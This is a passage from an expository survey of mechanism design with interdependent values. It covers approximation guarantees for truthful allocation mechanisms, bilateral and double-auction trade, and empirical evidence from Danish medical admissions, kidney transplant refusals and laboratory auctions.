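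Shares make sense only if values are never negative, so the school example needs a nonnegative value for each school. Let b be worth 0.75 to each agent, and let a be worth s1 + 0.5·s2 to agent 1 and s2 + 0.5·s1 to agent 2. This leaves the gains from a over b unchanged.

### Why a guarantee needs some condition on values

In *Combinatorial Auctions with Interdependent Valuations*, Eden, Feldman and colleagues (2019) describe a sale of one object to two buyers in which only buyer 1 has a signal. If the signal is 0, the object is worth 1 to buyer 1 and nothing to buyer 2. If the signal is 1, the object is worth 2 to buyer 1 and, say, 1,000 to buyer 2.

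A mechanism without lotteries must give buyer 1 the object at signal 0, or it achieves no value there. Under EPIC, her chance of winning cannot fall as her signal and value rise, so she must also win at signal 1, where the mechanism then achieves only 2 out of a possible 1,000. Replacing 1,000 with a larger number makes this share as small as we like. A coin toss always achieves at least half the possible value. No lottery can guarantee much more, because if buyer 1 wins more than half the time at signal 0, she must also do so at signal 1.

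With many bidders, lotteries don't help much either. Suppose each of n bidders has a signal of 0 or 1, and the object is worth 1 to a bidder if all the others' signals are 1, and almost nothing otherwise. When every signal is 1, some bidder wins with probability at most 1/n. If her signal were 0, only she would value the object at 1, but her chance of winning could be no higher. So no mechanism can guarantee more than about 1/n of the highest possible value, which a random draw achieves.

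Single crossing fails in both examples. But with two objects, even single crossing for each object is not enough. In the next example, based on one by Eden and colleagues, only agent 1 has a signal.

| | a, signal 0 | b, signal 0 | a, signal 1 | b, signal 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to agent 1 | 1 | 0 | 102 | 100 |
| Value to agent 2 | 0 | 1 | 100 | 1 |

Agent 1's signal raises her own value for each object by more than it raises agent 2's. She should get a at signal 0 and b at signal 1, where giving her b makes the total 200 instead of 103. But the amount by which she values a over b rises from 1 to 2, so no price makes her choose a at signal 0 and b at signal 1. Without lotteries, a mechanism for such cases can guarantee at most half the best total. Eden and colleagues find a similar example in which the limit is 85% even with lotteries. The problem doesn't arise in the school example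 because nobody's signal affects the value of b.

### Signals that substitute for one another

In the example with n bidders, each signal is useful only in combination with all the others. Guarantees become possible when signals are more like substitutes. Three conditions matter here:

- *Submodularity over signals*: a rise in one agent's signal adds no more to anyone's value when the other signals are high than when they are low.
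- *Subadditivity over signals*: if we split the signals into two groups, the value given all of them is at most the value given the first group plus the value given the second, with missing signals counted as zero.
- *Separability*: an agent's value is the sum of a part that depends on her own signal and a part that depends on the others'.

Submodularity implies subadditivity when values are never negative. Weighted sums of signals, as in the school example, meet all three conditions. If an object is worth the highest of the signals, its value is submodular but not separable. The product of two signals meets none of the three, so the case where news about a school's music department matters only if its teacher is good remains difficult.

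### Estimating values from the losers' signals

Eden and colleagues' mechanism removes the incentive to lie by making sure that no potential winner's report affects the estimate of another potential winner's value.

1. The designer tosses a coin for each agent to make her either a potential winner or a certain loser, who will get nothing.
2. Everyone reports their signals. The designer estimates each potential winner's values from her own signal and the losers' signals, counting the other potential winners' signals as zero.
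3. The designer assigns the objects to the potential winners so as to maximise the total estimated value.
4. Each winner pays the VCG price based on the estimates, plus whatever the ignored signals add to the value of her object.

Suppose both parents are potential winners and their signals are (0.9, 0.8). The estimates of a's value are 0.9 and 0.8, so agent 1 gets a. The VCG part of her price is 0.05, because agent 2 takes b, worth 0.75, instead of a, worth an estimated 0.8. Agent 2's signal adds 0.40 to a's value to agent 1, so agent 1 pays another 0.40. The total, 0.45, equals the generalised VCG price.

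The extra charge cancels the difference between an agent's true value and her estimated value. She is left with the total estimated value minus an amount she cannot affect, so she wants to report her true signal. Separability ensures that her report can affect the extra charge only by changing which object she gets.

For any agent and any split of the others into two groups, the coin tosses are as likely to make the first group losers and the second potential winners as the reverse. By submodularity, the estimates of her value in these two cases add up to at least her true value, so they average at least half of it. She is a potential winner only half the time, so on average she adds at least a quarter of her true value to the estimated total if potential winners get the same objects as in the truly best assignment. The designer picks the assignment with the highest estimated total, which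 is at least as high as this one, so the mechanism secures at least a quarter of the best possible value on average.

This guarantee covers assignment problems, in which each agent wants only one object, and an agent may have a separate signal about each object. Jehiel and Moldovanu showed that such signals generally rule out exact efficiency, but a designer can still guarantee a quarter of the highest possible total value.

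Without separability, Eden and colleagues have a guarantee only when each signal is a single number with k possible values. The guaranteed share is 1/(k + 3), or about 7% with 11 values. They leave open whether a fixed share can be guaranteed without separability, even when each agent wants only one object. For selling a single object, *Better Approximation for Interdependent SOS Valuations* (Lu, Sun and Zhou, 2022) raises the guarantee from 25% to 30%. The upper limit is 50%.

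### What is a guarantee of a quarter worth?

A worst-case guarantee can be a poor guide to a mechanism's performance in ordinary cases. The table shows how four rules perform in the school example, with averages taken over independent, uniform signals.

| Rule | Share of the best total in the worst case | Share on average |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed assignment | 71% | 95% |
| Coin toss | 86% | 95% |
| Random sampling | 50% | 53% |
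| Generalised VCG | 100% | 100% |

Random sampling does worst because it often leaves a place empty. In general, drawing lots to assign n objects to n agents secures at least 1/n of the best total, so with four agents or fewer it guarantees at least as much as random sampling. Random sampling becomes attractive when there are many agents, they suit very different objects, and either single crossing fails or signals have several dimensions.

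The shares also depend on where we set the zero point for values. If both schools were worth 10 more to each parent, the choice between them would be the same, but every rule that filled both places would secure at least 97% of the best total. With the original values, a coin toss secures 86% of the best total, but it scores zero on the measure used in earlier sections, which was the gain over a coin toss.

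Parents who are certain to lose are a bigger problem for a school district. The district cannot give them the leftover places, because a loser could then gain by lying to steer another parent away from a school. The second parent in a serial dictatorship that uses both reports could gain in the same way. The district could set some places aside beforehand and assign them to the losers by lottery, but it would then have fewer places to assign using what parents know.

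Exclusion matters even more when everyone shares the same outcome. In *Interdependent Public Projects*, Cohen, Feldman and colleagues (2022) study a community choosing one of m projects, such as a library or a bridge. They show that, even with separable, submodular values, mechanisms that choose randomly among EPIC rules cannot guarantee more than 1/m of the best total value, which is no better than picking a project at random. If the community can keep some people from using the project, random sampling again guarantees a quarter of the best total value.

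A designer who knows the distribution of signals doesn't need to choose losers and potential winners at random. Some fixed split must do at least as well on average as a random one, and the designer can choose it in advance. But the average value can still be poor. In the two-buyer example, if buyer 1's signal is 1 only once in 1,001 sales, the best average value is about 2, and no EPIC mechanism achieves much more than 1. Such a distribution is contrived, however, and a designer who knows that signals are well behaved will usually prefer a mechanism designed for such signals.

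### When value functions are private too

The results so far assume that the designer knows how each agent's values depend on the signals. *Private Interdependent Valuations* (Eden, Goldner and Zheng, 2022) drops this assumption and has each bidder for a single object report both her signal and her value function. Unlike in Dasgupta and Maskin's auction, the bidders need not know one another's functions.

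Suppose the object is worth s1·s2 to each of two bidders, and both signals are 1. Without a lottery, one bidder must lose, say bidder 2. Suppose instead that bidder 2's signal is 0 and the object is worth 0.5 + s2 to her. It is then worth nothing to bidder 1 and 0.5 to bidder 2, so any mechanism with a guarantee must sell it to bidder 2 for at most 0.5. In the first case, bidder 2 could therefore report this signal and valuation function, and buy an object worth 1 to her for at most 0.5.

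Single crossing still holds but no longer helps, because a bidder can under-report her signal to lower her rivals' computed values, then report a more generous value function to offset the effect on her own. With n bidders and no assumption beyond single crossing, no mechanism can guarantee more than 1/n of the maximum value, even with lotteries. If each bidder's value depends on at most k other signals, a mechanism can guarantee 1/(2k + 2) of the maximum, and none can guarantee more than 1/(k + 1).

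Under submodularity, Eden, Goldner and Zheng guarantee a share of the maximum value on the order of 1/(log n)², where n is the number of bidders. In 2023, *Constant Approximation for Private Interdependent Valuations* improved this to a fixed share for any number of bidders. Its mechanism compares each bidder's value with her rivals' values, calculated as if her signal were the one that makes them lowest, so her report affects her chance of winning only through her own value.

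When the seller discounts rivals' values in this way, many bidders might each look like the winner. Submodularity prevents this. If we remove each bidder's signal in turn and measure how much a rival's value falls, the falls cannot add up to more than the value itself, so only a few bidders can make a large difference to it.

A 2024 successor, also called *Private Interdependent Valuations*, put the best earlier guarantee at 1/5.55, or 18%, and described the extension beyond single objects as a major open problem. The 2023 mechanism also covers identical objects when each bidder wants only one, but not different objects, such as the schools in an assignment problem.

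### Agents who arrive one at a time

Feldman, Mauras and colleagues (2025), in *Online Combinatorial Allocation with Interdependent Values*, study a designer who assigns objects to agents arriving in random order. When an agent arrives, the designer must immediately and irrevocably give her an object or send her away with nothing. Their benchmark is the best assignment possible when everyone's signals are known from the start.

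Their truthful mechanism combines Eden and colleagues' random sampling with Rebecca Reiffenhäuser's 2019 mechanism for private values. With 100 agents, it works as follows.

1. The first 50 agents report their signals and get nothing. The designer uses these signals, together with each later agent's own signal, to estimate that agent's values.
2. The next 18 agents also get nothing, but their estimated values show how strong the competition is.
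3. When each of the last 32 agents arrives, the designer finds the best assignment of the remaining objects among all the agents who have come since the first 50. If this assignment gives the new arrival an object, she gets it. If not, she leaves with nothing.
4. After everyone has arrived, each winner pays the amount by which her arrival reduced the others' estimated total, plus whatever the signals missing from her estimate add to the value of her object.

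An agent's payoff is again the estimated total minus an amount she cannot affect, so the mechanism is EPIC for every order of arrival. If values are separable and subadditive over signals, it guarantees at least 1/(4e) of the benchmark, about 9%, when the number of agents is large. The factor of 1/4 comes from using only the first half's signals and excluding those agents, and the factor of 1/e comes from making irrevocable decisions about the rest.

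| How values depend on signals | Guarantee if agents are honest anyway | Guarantee with truthful incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Private values | 37% | 37% |
| Subadditive | 18% | 9% |

The truthful guarantee for subadditive signals also requires separability. If agents report honestly without incentives, the designer can use every signal reported so far and exclude only the first 37% of arrivals.

A winner doesn't learn her price until the end, because it depends on later agents' signals. If those agents exaggerate, she pays for quality the object doesn't have. The guarantee also assumes that agents cannot choose when to arrive. Here the first 68 have no chance of getting an object, so any of them who could arrive later would do so.

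### One buyer and one seller

EPIC can be too strict for trade, where both sides must agree and the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays. *Interdependent Bilateral Trade* (Dobzinski, Eden and colleagues, 2025) considers a seller with a signal x, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and a buyer with no information. For example, the object might be worth x + 0.01 to the seller and 4x to the buyer.

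When the seller's signal x is 0, the buyer and seller cannot trade without one of them losing. If a seller with a higher signal could sell at a price that covered her own value, a seller with a signal of 0 would claim the higher signal and sell too. So the only EPIC mechanism that never leaves either side worse off allows no trade, and it yields about a quarter of the best average value.

Under Bayesian incentive compatibility (BIC), if each side is required only to expect no loss, the designer can post a price of 1.01. The seller always accepts, and the buyer accepts because the object is worth 2 on average. The object changes hands every time and almost no value is lost, although the buyer will regret the purchase whenever x is below about 0.25.

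Other cases are harder because agreeing to trade reveals information. A buyer who accepts a price probably has good news about the object, which makes the seller less willing to sell, while a seller who accepts probably has bad news, which makes the buyer less willing to buy. For example, no posted price leads to any trade if the object is worth x_b + 2·x_s to the buyer and x_s + 2·x_b to the seller, where x_b and x_s are their signals.

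Dobzinski and colleagues classify cases by how much of each side's average value comes from its own signal. Their bounds apply to Bayesian incentive-compatible (BIC) mechanisms when each value is a sum of separate terms, one for each signal.

| Part of seller's value from own signal | Part of buyer's value from own signal | Share of best average total value a mechanism can secure |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | At least 1/2 |
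| None | β, less than all | At least (1 − β)/(2 − β) |
| All | β | At least β/4, or 18% with single crossing |
| Some but not all | All | No fixed share, even with single crossing |
| Some but not all | None | No fixed share |

A guarantee of a fixed share of the efficient value may hold when the seller knows her own value exactly but fail when that value depends even slightly on the buyer's signal.

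If values rise linearly with uniformly distributed signals, a simple rule guarantees at least a fifth of the expected value that efficient allocation would achieve. The seller keeps the object if her average value is at least a quarter of the buyer's. Otherwise, the designer posts a price equal to half the buyer's average value, which is high enough that the seller always accepts.

However, these guarantees apply to the total value, not the gains from trade. In the trading example of the previous section, where each side gives half weight to the other's signal, the seller keeps the object under the rule. This secures 90% of the best average total value but none of the gains from trade. Dobzinski and colleagues leave open the question of when a mechanism can secure a useful share of those gains.

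### Many buyers and sellers

In a large market, a mechanism can satisfy EPIC, keep trade voluntary and be almost fully efficient. Kojima and Yamashita (2017), in *Double auction with interdependent values*, achieve this for identical units when each trader's signal is a single number and single crossing holds. Their mechanism divides the buyers and sellers into groups and allows trade only within a group. It bases each group's reference price on the other groups' reports, so members cannot influence their own group's reference price.

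A seller might still exaggerate her signal to make the buyers in her group want more units. To prevent this, the designer counts a buyer as willing only if she would pay the reference price even if all the group's sellers had the lowest possible signals. Likewise, a seller counts as willing only if she would sell at that price even if all the group's buyers had the highest possible signals. If there are more willing buyers than units for sale, or the reverse, a generalised VCG auction decides who trades.

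Each buyer pays her value at her lowest winning signal, as in the generalised VCG mechanism, and each seller receives her value at the highest signal with which she would still have sold. Buyers therefore never pay less than the reference price, and sellers never receive more, so the organiser cannot run a deficit. In one of Kojima and Yamashita's examples, the reference price is 1.9 and a buyer pays 2.1 for her first unit. The extra 0.2 is the amount the seller's signal adds to the buyer's value. The designer ignored this amount when deciding whether the buyer was willing to buy.

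With more groups, each reference price is based on more of the market's information, but a buyer is more likely to be in a different group from the sellers she should trade with. Kojima and Yamashita let the number of groups grow without limit, but more slowly than the fifth root of the number of traders, which is only 10 for 100,000 traders.

With this choice, the expected value of what each trader buys or sells approaches its level in a competitive market. The proof assumes that one trader's signal has little effect on anyone else's value in a large market, and that signals are independent once an underlying state is known. The result holds on average over signals, unlike random sampling's guarantee, so particular sets of signals may still lead to poor trades.

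The organiser may also collect more from buyers than it pays to sellers, and the surplus per trader may not become negligible as the market grows. If this money leaves the market, traders can remain noticeably worse off than under perfect competition, even though almost all the right trades take place. The organiser can keep the money in the market by naming one trader in advance, perhaps at random, to receive it.

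## Are values interdependent in real assignments, and how do people behave when they are?

The theory assumes that agents' values depend on one another's information and that agents draw the right conclusions from it. Both assumptions are hard to test. If two people turn down the same object, the second may have learned something from the first, or the two may have similar tastes. Researchers have tried to separate these explanations in two field studies. Laboratory experimenters avoid the problem by telling people exactly how their values depend on one another's signals.

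### Danish medical schools

Friedrich, Hackmann and colleagues (2024), in *Interdependent Values in Matching Markets*, study admissions to the medical programmes at Copenhagen, Aarhus and Odense from 1994 to 2013, when 44,694 people applied to at least one. Here the programmes' values are interdependent, because each wants students who will finish, and a rival programme or the student may know something about her chances. Programmes care about this partly because most of their public funding depends on the exams their students pass. About one student in eight drops out within three years. A central office matches the two sides by deferred acceptance. Programmes make offers to their favourite applicants, each applicant provisionally keeps her best offer, and programmes whose offers are rejected make new ones to the next applicants on their lists. Programmes fill some seats on school grades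 alone and the rest on their own assessment of each applicant.

In 2002, Odense added a knowledge test and an interview to its assessment. Its three-year dropout rate fell by 7.1 percentage points relative to the other programmes. At Aarhus, the dropout rate among students who had ranked Odense higher rose by 12.1 points relative to students who had not. Aarhus gets such students only after Odense has rejected them, and once Odense screened applicants better, a rejection was a stronger sign that a student would drop out. But the estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 6.1 points. The rise may also have occurred because the new assessment took more effort, leading less committed students to stop applying for Odense's assessed seats and go to Aarhus instead.

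To isolate what rivals know, Friedrich and colleagues compare pairs of applicants whom both Odense and Aarhus assessed. When Odense ranks one applicant above another, Aarhus is only 6 points more likely to do the same. Yet Odense's ranking predicts dropout even after controlling for Aarhus's ranking, grades and home region. Similar tastes alone would not explain this, because the programmes would then tend to rank applicants alike, and Odense's ranking would not help Aarhus predict who would drop out. Reversing Odense's order shifts the expected difference between the pair's dropout rates by 12.6 points. Some of that shift may arise because the applicant Odense prefers is more likely to study there. Among pairs in which both applicants enrolled elsewhere, the shift is 6.1 points, which is a better guide to what Aarhus could learn from Odense.

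Students also know something about themselves. Among those who got in on grades alone, students who had also applied for an assessed seat were 2.7 percentage points less likely to drop out. The programmes had not used their essays or interviews to select them, so the difference probably reflects motivation.

Whether programmes respond to this as theory predicts is less clear. Aarhus should be wary of applicants who prefer Odense. It may not use their preference lists, but it knows where they live, and applicants tend to prefer their local programme. Before 2002, both programmes ranked local applicants higher than their grades would suggest. Odense stopped after its reform, which makes sense if it trusted its own assessment more. Aarhus now had a stronger reason to favour locals, but it began to favour applicants from other regions. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that Odense's rejections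 may have mattered less for those applicants, but they accept that Aarhus may not have been responding strategically.

They also fit two models of the market. The private-value model predicts that, after the reform, the share of students offered a place at Odense who enrolled and stayed three years would fall by 5.3 points, but it rose by 12.4. The interdependent-value model correctly predicts a rise, but of only 5.5 points. Both models underestimate the change for students at Aarhus who preferred Odense. Their share fell by 23.6 points relative to other students at Aarhus, while the models predict falls of 2.3 and 3.1.

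The simulations should therefore be treated with some caution. They suggest that sharing all information would raise the proportion of students who stay by 7 percentage points at Odense and 22 at Aarhus. Showing programmes each applicant's first choice would achieve almost nothing because applicants would start to misreport it, as Hackmann explains in *What Schools and Students Don't Know About Each Other*. The study is good evidence that schools' values for students are interdependent, but it doesn't test whether students' values for schools are, since the model assumes that students know their own preferences.

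### Kidneys that other patients refused

Zhang (2009), in *The Sound of Silence*, studies the US transplant system, which offers a deceased donor's kidney to compatible patients in order of priority until someone accepts it. A patient who receives an offer therefore knows that everyone ahead of her has refused, but not why. The data cover 9,384 decisions by 338 patients in one Texas region on 275 kidneys that somebody eventually accepted. Patients accepted only 2.9% of offers, and the average kidney went to the 34th patient in line.

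Zhang's opening evidence is 58 pairs of kidneys, each pair from a single donor. On average, the kidney accepted earlier went to the 30th patient and the one accepted later went to the 45th, which Zhang takes as a sign that early refusals cause later ones. The evidence is weak because sorting each pair this way guarantees a gap. If every patient had the same 2.9% chance of accepting, luck alone would put the two kidneys more than 15 places apart on average.

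A better test controls for characteristics of the patient and the kidney, including tissue match and time in cold storage. With these controls, each earlier refusal lowers the odds of acceptance by about 1.4%, so 30 refusals lower them by about a third. But patients might all be reacting to a fault in the kidney that their doctors could see and Zhang could not.

To separate the two, Zhang models patients who each have a private opinion of the kidney, perhaps from a doctor, and who revise it in light of earlier refusals. If everyone saw the same fault, private opinions would not differ, and the next patient would learn nothing new from a refusal. Zhang uses the data to reject this special case of the model. A patient's place in line also changes from one kidney to the next, so Zhang can compare the same patient's decisions after few refusals and after many, which helps to separate learning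 from lasting differences in taste.

The test relies on assumptions about how quality and opinions are distributed. Zhang also notes that simple imitation could produce similar behaviour. Because the model assumes that patients revise their opinions correctly, it cannot show whether they infer too much from a refusal.

Zhang then simulates what would happen if patients used more or less information. In the table, a decision counts as wrong when the patient would have decided differently if she had known the kidney's true quality.

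| What patients take into account | Wrong refusals | Wrong acceptances | Patients' total expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own opinion only | 3.9% | 7.9% | 64.9 |
| Their own opinion and earlier refusals | 10.1% | 0.8% | 88.6 |
| Their own and earlier patients' opinions | 1.3% | 1.4% | 102.2 |

Learning from refusals makes patients too reluctant to accept, but they are much better off than if they ignored refusals. Sharing opinions would do better still, coming close to the 102.6 that patients could achieve if they knew the true quality. Zhang suggests letting patients pass on their reasons for refusing. They would have little reason to lie, because a patient who has refused a kidney no longer has a stake in it. Serial dictatorship worked without money for the same reason when influence ran in only one direction.

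### Auctions in the laboratory

In *An experimental analysis of auctions with interdependent valuations*, Kirchkamp and Moldovanu (2001) ran six experiments with 96 participants in all. Groups of three bid for one object as if seated around a table. Each bidder saw her own signal, between 0 and 100. The object was worth to her that signal plus α times the signal of the neighbour on her right, where α ranged from 0.3 to 2.

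The bidder with the highest signal does not always value the object most. If α is 0.5 and bidders 1, 2 and 3 have signals of 24, 0 and 16, they value the object at 24, 8 and 28. In the equilibrium of a sealed-bid second-price auction, bidder 1 wins although bidder 3 values the object most, and errors of this kind occur a quarter of the time. In an English auction, the price rises until only one bidder remains, and bidders can learn from the price at which a rival drops out. If α is at most 1, the English auction has an efficient ex post equilibrium, in which no bidder would change her strategy even if she knew everyone's signals. Ex post equilibrium is the counterpart of ex post incentive compatibility (EPIC) for auctions in which bidders do not report signals directly.

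The English auction was more efficient in all six experiments at α = 0.5, the only weight at which all six tested both auctions. As theory predicts, its advantage came from cases in which the bidder with the highest signal did not have the highest value. Even in those cases, the English auction was not fully efficient.

The shortfall comes mainly from one difficult inference. When the first bidder drops out, the neighbour on her left can work out her own value for the object, because the drop-out price has just revealed the only other signal she needs. Bidders in this position responded to that price about as strongly as theory predicts, but only two thirds as strongly as they should have to their own signals. The neighbour on the right has a harder problem, because her value depends on the signal of the rival who is still bidding, and that rival may be staying in only because of what the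 drop-out price revealed. Bidders in this position responded to their own signals and to the drop-out price less than a fifth as strongly as they should have. Even if these bidders always outbid their remaining rival, the English auction would still be more efficient than the sealed-bid one whenever α is above 0.5.

In the sealed-bid auction, bids were on average only 1% above equilibrium, but we can't tell from this whether subjects allowed for the winner's curse. A bidder who ignores the curse and bids her own signal plus α times 50, the average signal, bids too much when her signal is low and too little when it is high. Kirchkamp and Moldovanu fit a straight line through zero, which averages these errors out. With evenly spread signals, an ordinary fit of this kind to the naive bids would give exactly the equilibrium slope, 1 + 0.75α. Subjects with low signals did tend to overbid, as naive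 bidders would.

Turocy and Cason (2015), in *Bidding in first-price and second-price interdependent-values auctions*, avoided this ambiguity by varying how interdependent the values were while keeping the equilibrium bids the same. Subjects who reasoned correctly should therefore not have changed their bids. The rival theory, *cursed equilibrium*, assumes that bidders underestimate how much others' bids depend on those others' private information. It predicts that bidders with low signals will bid more as interdependence grows. Bids did change, and Turocy and Cason report some support for cursed equilibrium.

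The school example shows why such mistakes can hurt bidders without making the outcome less efficient. In a second-price auction for school a, a parent with signal s should bid 1.5s − 0.75. If she ignores what winning would reveal, she bids her average gain, s − 0.5. With a signal of 0.2, she bids −0.30 instead of −0.45, and with 0.9, she bids 0.40 instead of 0.60. If both parents make this mistake, the one with the higher signal still gets a, and the one with the lower signal can win only if the two parents reason differently.

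In *Efficiency in Auctions with Private and Common Values* (2002), Goeree and Offerman find a similar pattern in first-price auctions, where the winner pays her own bid. The object's value had a private part and a part common to everyone, so bidders had two kinds of information, and even rational bidding would not be fully efficient. Some subjects suffered the winner's curse. But they weighed the two kinds of information roughly as rational bidders would, and efficiency was close to the predicted level, so most of the loss would have occurred even with rational bidders. In *Inefficient Markets* (2012), Goeree and Zhang explain that the loss arises because prices don't reveal everything traders know. If they did, the common part would add the same known amount to everyone's value, and the objects would go to the people who value them most.

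Experience may move people closer to equilibrium, but the evidence is mixed. Ahlberg's *Multi-unit common value auctions* (2012) found that subjects did move closer over time in auctions of several units with a common value. Kirchkamp and Moldovanu found no significant change in overbidding over time. Parents choose a school only a few times, so inexperienced subjects are probably the better comparison.

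### The curse of acceptance

Kloosterman and Troyan (2020), in *School choice with asymmetric information*, study deferred acceptance when some students know more than others about the schools. When students propose, listing schools in one's true order is a dominant strategy if values are private, but generally not if they are interdependent, and less informed students may end up worse off. This is because an uninformed student is more likely to get into a school when informed students have avoided it. Kloosterman and Troyan call this a *curse of acceptance*, and it is the school choice version of the winner's curse.

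Suppose school a is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0 to both parents, while school b is worth 0.4. Parent 1 knows a's value and has priority there. Parent 2 does not know a's value and has priority at b. Parent 2 does better by listing b first, which guarantees her 0.4, even though a is worth 0.5 on average. If she lists a first, she gets b when a is good, because parent 1 takes a, and she gets a when it is worth 0, because parent 1 lists b first. She then averages only 0.2.

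School b is what Kloosterman and Troyan call a secure school for parent 2, because it has enough places for her and everyone with higher priority there. *school choice with common preferences* (2020), a post on Al Roth's blog, Market Design, summarises their remedy, which is to set priorities so that every student has a secure school. If all students would rank the schools the same way once they knew the facts, telling the truth is then a dominant strategy for informed students. In one equilibrium, uninformed students list their secure schools first and avoid the curse. In the two-parent example, this creates no value overall, because both places are filled either way. Parent 2 gains 0.2 on average and parent 1 loses 0.2.

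An experiment on the curse would have to rule out other reasons for playing safe. *School Choice and Loss Aversion* cites evidence that participants in deferred acceptance play dominated strategies even in the standard setting, and explains this behavior by their fear of disappointment. A student who lists her secure school first might be allowing for the curse, or she might dislike being turned down. Experimenters could separate these motives by keeping priorities fixed and varying only whether the other students have useful information.

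### What participants can manage

In none of these experiments do people report signals to a mechanism that assigns several different objects, so they provide no direct evidence on whether parents would be truthful under the generalised VCG mechanism, scoring-rule rewards or payments that depend on later results. Bidders in the English auction have to make the inferences themselves, whereas in a direct EPIC mechanism the designer makes them and a parent only has to believe that truth-telling is best if others are truthful. The dominated strategies that people play in deferred acceptance give some reason to doubt that parents would believe this. They also suggest that even a designer who achieved full dominance could not count on honest reports.

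People seem to learn better from events they have seen than from events they have to imagine. Kidney patients respond to other patients' refusals, and bidders in the English auction respond sensibly to a rival's exit when it bears directly on their own value. In a sealed-bid auction, bidders have to work out in advance what they could infer from winning, and they often fail. This is a reason to publish information before people choose, as Daddario and colleagues do between the two stages of their mechanism.

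It also bears on the choice between mechanisms that are only Bayesian incentive compatible (BIC) and those that are interim strategy-proof (ISP). The 90% lottery for parents whose signals averaged 0.7 and 0.3 relied on each parent realising that her answer mattered more in some cases than in others. If both parents overlook this and each names the school she prefers on average, then at signals of (0.55, 0.45) each gets the school she likes less. With a fair coin, a parent is right to name the school she prefers on average, even if she has never thought about what the other parent's answer might reveal.
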